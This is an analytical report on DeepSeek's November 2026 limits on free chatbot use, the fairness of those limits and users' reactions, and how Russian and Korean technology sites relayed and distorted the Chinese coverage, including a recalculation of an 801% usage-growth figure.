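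Defenders replied that DeepSeek had never charged them anything or shown them advertisements. Chaping agreed and asked why a company that served smaller portions when food ran short should be treated as a criminal. Others wanted DeepSeek to concentrate on training models and reaching AGI. Zhidx found commenters on DeepSeek's official accounts who argued that the company had never meant its chatbot for role-play or companionship.

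Some defenders went further and called the complainants "useless users" who wasted computing capacity. This is a poor argument, because a token in a love story takes as much computation to process as a token in a thesis, and DeepSeek's limits apply to both. Long conversations do take a lot of computation to resume after a break, whatever their subject.

Another version is that companion users give DeepSeek a lot of text that is little use for training. Youxi Putao suggests that this may have contributed to the decision, but cites no statement from the company. The text may be little use, but the same could be said of most everyday questions, and it would be odd to judge a chat service's users by their value as training data.

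The wish to put research first is more reasonable, because anyone who thinks AGI would bring great benefits could accept a worse chatbot in exchange. But there is little evidence that the saved capacity went to research.

### Were the limits fair?

The defenders are right that a free service has no general duty to offer unlimited use, since someone has to pay for the computing. Youxi Putao cites an estimate by the business publication LatePost that Doubao earned less than a million yuan a day in the first half of 2026 and spent tens of millions a day on computing. DeepSeek's costs may be very different, but it had no revenue from the chat to cover them. When capacity is short, it seems fair to limit people who pay nothing before people who pay per token.

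This argument works well for the daily quota and the input cap, which restrict only future use. It works less well for the inactivity limit, which DeepSeek applied to conversations people had started months earlier, when they had no reason to think a week away would matter. If they had known, they could have kept their conversations shorter or written summaries.

The export function makes this less serious, since nobody is known to have lost the text itself. DeepSeek could have done more at a modest cost. For example, it could have let each blocked conversation continue for one last message, so that the user could ask for a summary to take to a new one. For a conversation of 200,000 characters and a summary of 1,500 tokens, that would cost

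120,000 × 1/1,000,000 + 1,500 × 4/1,000,000 = 0.126 yuan

at off-peak API prices. A million such summaries would cost 126,000 yuan, although they would also put a burden on servers that were already short of capacity. DeepSeek could have spread them over several weeks of nights and weekends.

21st Century Business Herald says GPT and Grok now cut off free users when demand is high. If that is right, DeepSeek did not treat its users unusually badly, but its limits could still be unfair.

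### Was it fair not to announce them?

A shortage of computing capacity can justify a quota, but DeepSeek has a much weaker case for not publishing the quota's size, since publishing it would take almost no capacity. A student who knows that 30 messages remain can save them for the conclusion of a thesis instead of using them up on the footnotes.

One decent argument against advance warning is that, with a week's notice of the inactivity limit, users could have sent a short message to every old conversation to keep it open. Each message might have caused the full prefill that DeepSeek probably wanted to avoid. The company has not given this reason, and it would only justify silence before the limits began. DeepSeek could still have published the rules the day they took effect.

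DeepSeek's silence about the seven-day rule doesn't stop users from getting around it for long, because the on-screen notice reveals it. A careful user can now send "hello" to each story every six days. DeepSeek may have deleted the cache by then, in which case the limit would cause some of the expensive visits it was supposed to stop. No report mentions users doing this, but it is an obvious workaround.

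### Reactions outside China and signs that users left

The known reactions from outside China are mostly a few Reddit posts that the technology publication Zimubang collected. Reddit is blocked in mainland China, so the posters were probably abroad, though some Chinese users get around the block. They raised much the same concerns as users in China. The user who had another model compress a long history is the clearest known example of someone changing how they worked because of the limits.

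There is less evidence from Russian users. The Russian site Lifehacker (Лайфхакер, 2026) reported on 16 November, in *Пользователям DeepSeek начали урезать лимиты*, that users had begun to complain, but it took this from IT Home and quoted no Russians. An early copy of the article has no reader comments. No reactions from Korean users are known. People may well have discussed the limits on Russian and Korean forums without any reporter noticing.

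It is also unknown how many people stopped using DeepSeek. Some asked on social media for a similar app, and ifanr's guide suggests interest in the API, but neither shows how many people switched. QuestMobile counted 123 million monthly users of the app in September. The audience was shrinking before the limits, so a lower figure for November or December would not prove that the limits drove people away.

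Companion users had few easy alternatives. SillyTavern, the best-known free program for elaborate role-play, has to be connected to a model and takes a lot of setting up. Youxi Putao guesses from downloads and the size of online communities that at most a few hundred thousand people can run it reliably. Dedicated companion apps are simpler, and ByteDance's Maoxiang sells a membership for 25 yuan a month, but such services can disappear. Character.AI, one of the oldest, went bankrupt in 2026. In August it had taken in $5.3 million and spent $13.3 million on about 12 million monthly users.

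## How the Russian and Korean technology press reported the limits

Users posted screenshots of DeepSeek's notices about the limits from 15 November. Chinese reporters summarised those posts the next morning, and foreign sites rewrote the Chinese articles within hours.

### From screenshots to the foreign press

The STAR Market Daily, IT Home and DoNews reported the limits within half an hour of one another on the morning of Monday 16 November. Yicai's longer article was online by 15:41, when the financial site CFi (中财网) carried its opening paragraphs.

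IT Home was the main source for reports abroad. TechNode credited it in English that afternoon, and the Russian site Lifehacker did so that evening, Beijing time. *DeepSeek не хватает мощностей* (CNews, 2026), from a Russian business technology site, also credited IT Home that evening. *DeepSeek因算力不足限额使用，免费模式可持续性引关注* (Sputnik, 2026) drew on the STAR Market Daily instead. Sputnik is Russian state media, but this report was in Chinese for Chinese readers.

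| Beijing time, 16 November | Outlet | Source it names for the limits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 11:20 | STAR Market Daily | Users |
| 11:44 | IT Home | Users |
| 11:50 | DoNews | Users on social networks |
| 14:35 | TechNode | IT Home |
| 14:43 | Sputnik | STAR Market Daily |
| By 15:41 | Yicai | Users on social networks |
| 18:21 | CNews | IT Home |
| 18:41 | Lifehacker | IT Home |

The last two times assume that the Russian sites use Moscow time, which is five hours behind Beijing. When TechNode, CNews and Lifehacker make the same claim about the limits, they are probably repeating one article, so their agreement is not extra evidence that the claim is true.

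### 3DNews and the company's explanation

The Russian technology site 3DNews also reported the limits on 16 November. It led with a record load on DeepSeek and wrote that the company blamed a shortage of computing capacity, but also that DeepSeek had given no clear explanation.

3DNews's two statements seem to contradict each other, but both have some basis. As far as anyone knows, DeepSeek blamed capacity for the limits only in notices shown to users in the chat, so the first statement must rest on screenshots of those notices, probably by way of a Chinese article. The second fairly describes what DeepSeek left out, such as any reason for the input cap.

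The "record load" is hard to verify, because DeepSeek doesn't publish the load on its servers. 3DNews probably took its figures from Yicai, which reported that afternoon that V4.1 Flash ranked first on OpenRouter with 59.2 trillion tokens in a week. Even if that was a record for OpenRouter, the total doesn't include the free chat service.

3DNews described the daily quota as a number of messages, and the other two Russian sites, Lifehacker and CNews, described it as a limit on requests. No published rule supports this. The idea may have come from translation, since DoNews and Southern Metropolis Daily both used 每日对话额度 ("daily conversation quota"), which is easy to read as a count of messages. ifanr later described the quota in a similar way, so the Russian sites may turn out to be right, but they had no evidence on 16 November.

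### What Lifehacker and CNews kept and changed

Lifehacker was the more careful of the two sites that credited IT Home. It described the inactivity limit correctly, gave the input cap as about 40,000 characters and wrote that DeepSeek had not issued a statement or said when it might lift the limits. It also wrote that the limits did not seem to have affected everyone yet, which was a reasonable reading of the Chinese reports, since they mention only "some users" or "many users".

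Lifehacker made small changes to the notices and the numbers. Its translation of the quota notice adds the word "daily", which is not in the Chinese. It also gives the limit as 40,000 *символов* (characters), which a Russian reader would take to mean 40,000 letters and spaces, or roughly 6,000 words. The Chinese reports leave open what counts as a character. TechNode avoided this problem by writing "Chinese characters".

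Lifehacker's advice was less helpful. It told users that they could only take the new limits into account until DeepSeek clarified the situation. DeepSeek's notice about old conversations had suggested exporting the history and continuing in another app. Lifehacker did not mention this option, which Russian novelists could have used to move their stories.

CNews made the limits sound harsher than the evidence supports. It left out the word "long" when it wrote that DeepSeek no longer supported conversations inactive for more than seven days, so readers would expect to lose short chats as well. It also wrote in its headline that the daily quota runs out "instantly". Some users did reach it quickly, but the best-known reports describe almost two hours of continuous use. CNews illustrated its account with a picture that it had generated with Google's Gemini and labelled as such, instead of a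 real screenshot that would have let readers check the wording.

The uncertainty about the cause also disappeared as the story spread. DoNews called rising demand one of the sources of pressure on DeepSeek. Lifehacker wrote that it might be one of the reasons for the high load. CNews, in its opening paragraph, called a sharp rise in demand "the reason" for the limits.

### Figures that were ten days old

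CNews, Lifehacker and TechNode all reported eight incidents since the start of October. They were repeating China Newsweek's 6 November count, and by 16 November the total had reached ten.

China Newsweek had also given the V4.1 Flash API's availability as 99.46% and its weekly token count as 33.6 trillion, up 801%. All four figures reappeared in DoNews on 16 November and in Lifehacker a few hours later. Somebody in the chain of reports most likely copied China Newsweek's figures without checking the status page again.

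DoNews and Lifehacker also converted the availability figure into about 47.3 hours of downtime a year. The arithmetic is correct, since

0.54% × 8,760 hours ≈ 47.3 hours,

but the original figure covers only August to October, when the actual downtime was about 12 hours. The yearly figure assumes that DeepSeek would have an outage as long as that of 15 October every three months. V4.1 Flash also did not exist until 10 September, so part of the period must describe an earlier model.

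### Did use really rise by 801% in a week?

The 801% figure, the most dramatic in the Russian coverage, arose because OpenRouter counted the new model version of 17 October separately. It does not mean that use of DeepSeek's model grew ninefold from one week to the next, three weeks before the limits.

DoNews' *周Token消耗榜丨164万亿近期首次回落，DeepSeek宕机与上新同步上演* gives the new version's total for its first two days as 3.72 trillion. The following week's count was 33.6 trillion, and

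33.6 / 3.72 ≈ 9.03,

which is a rise of about 803%, practically the published figure.

Measuring the real growth in V4.1 Flash's use requires adding the two versions together. DoNews' *周Token消耗榜丨DeepSeek独占平台四分之一，三位匿名模型“转正”后走向分化* gives combined totals for the next two weeks, which the table shows in trillions of tokens. The first row and the original version's count for 19 to 25 October are calculated from other figures in the two columns.

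| Week in 2026 | Original version | Version of 17 October | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 to 11 October | about 40.8 | – | about 40.8 |
| 12 to 18 October | 32.80 | 3.72 | 36.52 |
| 19 to 25 October | 18.00 | 33.60 | 51.60 |
| 26 October to 1 November | 14.90 | 48.10 | 63.00 |

Combined use of the two versions rose by 41% in the week for which the Russian sites reported a rise of 801%. The new version gained about 29.9 trillion tokens while the original lost 14.8 trillion, so developers switching from the original could account for about half of the new version's gain. They could switch without changing their code because DeepSeek kept the same access point for both.

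Even 41% probably overstates the trend, because the week before was unusually weak and included the outage of 15 October. Combined use was about 26% higher than in the week of 5 to 11 October, or up roughly 12% a week. That is still very fast growth, and use rose another 22% the week after. Growth at this rate fits a company gradually running out of capacity much better than a sudden ninefold jump would, since such a jump would probably have overwhelmed the servers in October rather than in mid-November.

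Song Xinyue had reported a similar figure in September in *是美国的4.7倍！中国AI大模型周调用量连续二十一周领跑* (宋欣悦, 2026), an article for National Business Daily. Weekly use of V4.1 Flash had risen by 219% to 15.8 trillion tokens in the week of 14 September. The model had come out on the Thursday of the previous week, so the figure compared seven days of use with four. Average daily use rose by about 82%.

The Russian sites could have found the explanation in the Chinese press. DoNews had written on 3 November that "version migration" accounted for much of the new version's growth. But its 16 November news report on the limits repeated the 801% figure without this explanation, so even a Russian reporter who compared several Chinese news items might have missed the problem.

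Lifehacker also compared the 33.6 trillion tokens with 7.22 trillion at the turn of July and August, as DoNews did, and concluded that use had more than quadrupled. But the earlier count is for V4 Flash, a different model, as 界面新闻's *超7万亿！DeepSeek V4 Flash单周调用量登顶全球第一* shows. The newer model, V4.1 Flash, also writes more. In tests by the firm Artificial Analysis that Song Xinyue cites, it used about 89,000 output tokens per task, up from about 62,000 for its predecessor. Some of the growth in tokens may therefore come from longer output for the same tasks.

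The conclusion is still roughly right. On 5 August, 界面新闻 found three DeepSeek models in OpenRouter's top ten, with 6.92, 3.45 and 2.97 trillion tokens, or 13.34 trillion together. If that chart covers a full week, the two V4.1 versions alone had 3.9 times that weekly total in late October. OpenRouter's total for all companies' models grew almost as fast, from 56.8 trillion around the start of August to 194 trillion in the last week of October, so much of DeepSeek's growth there may reflect more developers using the marketplace.

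### What the reports left out

The choice of Chinese source affected what foreign readers learned. Yicai reported several facts that Lifehacker did not, and Sputnik added an explanation that neither gave.

| Fact | Lifehacker | Sputnik | Yicai |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Some users reported a 72-hour limit | No | Yes | Yes |
| The API has separate rules | No | No | Yes |
| Export controls restrict the supply of chips | No | Yes | No |
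| Users cannot pay for more in the app | No | Only indirectly | Yes |
| DeepSeek had made no general announcement | Yes | No | Yes |

For a Russian company that had built a product on DeepSeek, the second fact mattered most. Lifehacker mentioned the API only in connection with outages, so its readers could not tell whether the limits also applied to developers. Nor did they learn that they could keep using DeepSeek through the API after reaching the daily quota.

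CNews, too, left out the 72-hour reports and the API's separate rules, but it mentioned that developers had found signs of a possible paid subscription in the website's code. On this point it was more informative than Lifehacker, which didn't mention a subscription, and it was right to call the subscription only a possibility.

Leaving out the 72-hour reports is easier to defend, since no outlet has quoted a notice with that number. Sputnik included them but wrote that DeepSeek had shortened a "retention period" to 72 hours. This wording could make readers think the company was deleting their conversations. It also implies that one rule had replaced another, whereas Yicai reported that some users encountered one period and some the other.

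Sputnik went beyond user reports to explain the shortage. It wrote that demand had surged, that free users have no financial reason to limit their use, and that export controls limit DeepSeek's access to advanced chips while Chinese replacements need more time. It named no source for this analysis. Other reporting strongly supports the point about chips, which helps explain why DeepSeek could not quickly add servers. Still, Sputnik is a Russian state outlet with an obvious political interest in blaming export controls. The article was written for readers in China, so it does not show what people in Russia read about the limits.

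### Korean reports

Searches for DeepSeek's Korean name, 딥시크, found no accessible Korean articles about the November limits. These results don't show how widely the Korean press covered them.

One Korean report does cover the outage a month earlier. On 17 October, Song Tae-seop described it for the news site Wikitree in *딥시크 4시간 50분 먹통…중국 AI 칩 수요 500만 개* (송태섭, 2026). The article puts the outage at 4 hours and 50 minutes, close to the 4 hours and 53 minutes between the start and end times reported in China, and correctly lists the website, app and API as affected.

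Song linked the outage to a national shortage of chips. The article puts Chinese demand for AI chips at 5 million and supply at no more than 3.5 million, which would leave at least 30% of demand unmet. These numbers help explain why DeepSeek might have trouble expanding, but they don't show that a lack of chips caused the outage, which DeepSeek had not explained.
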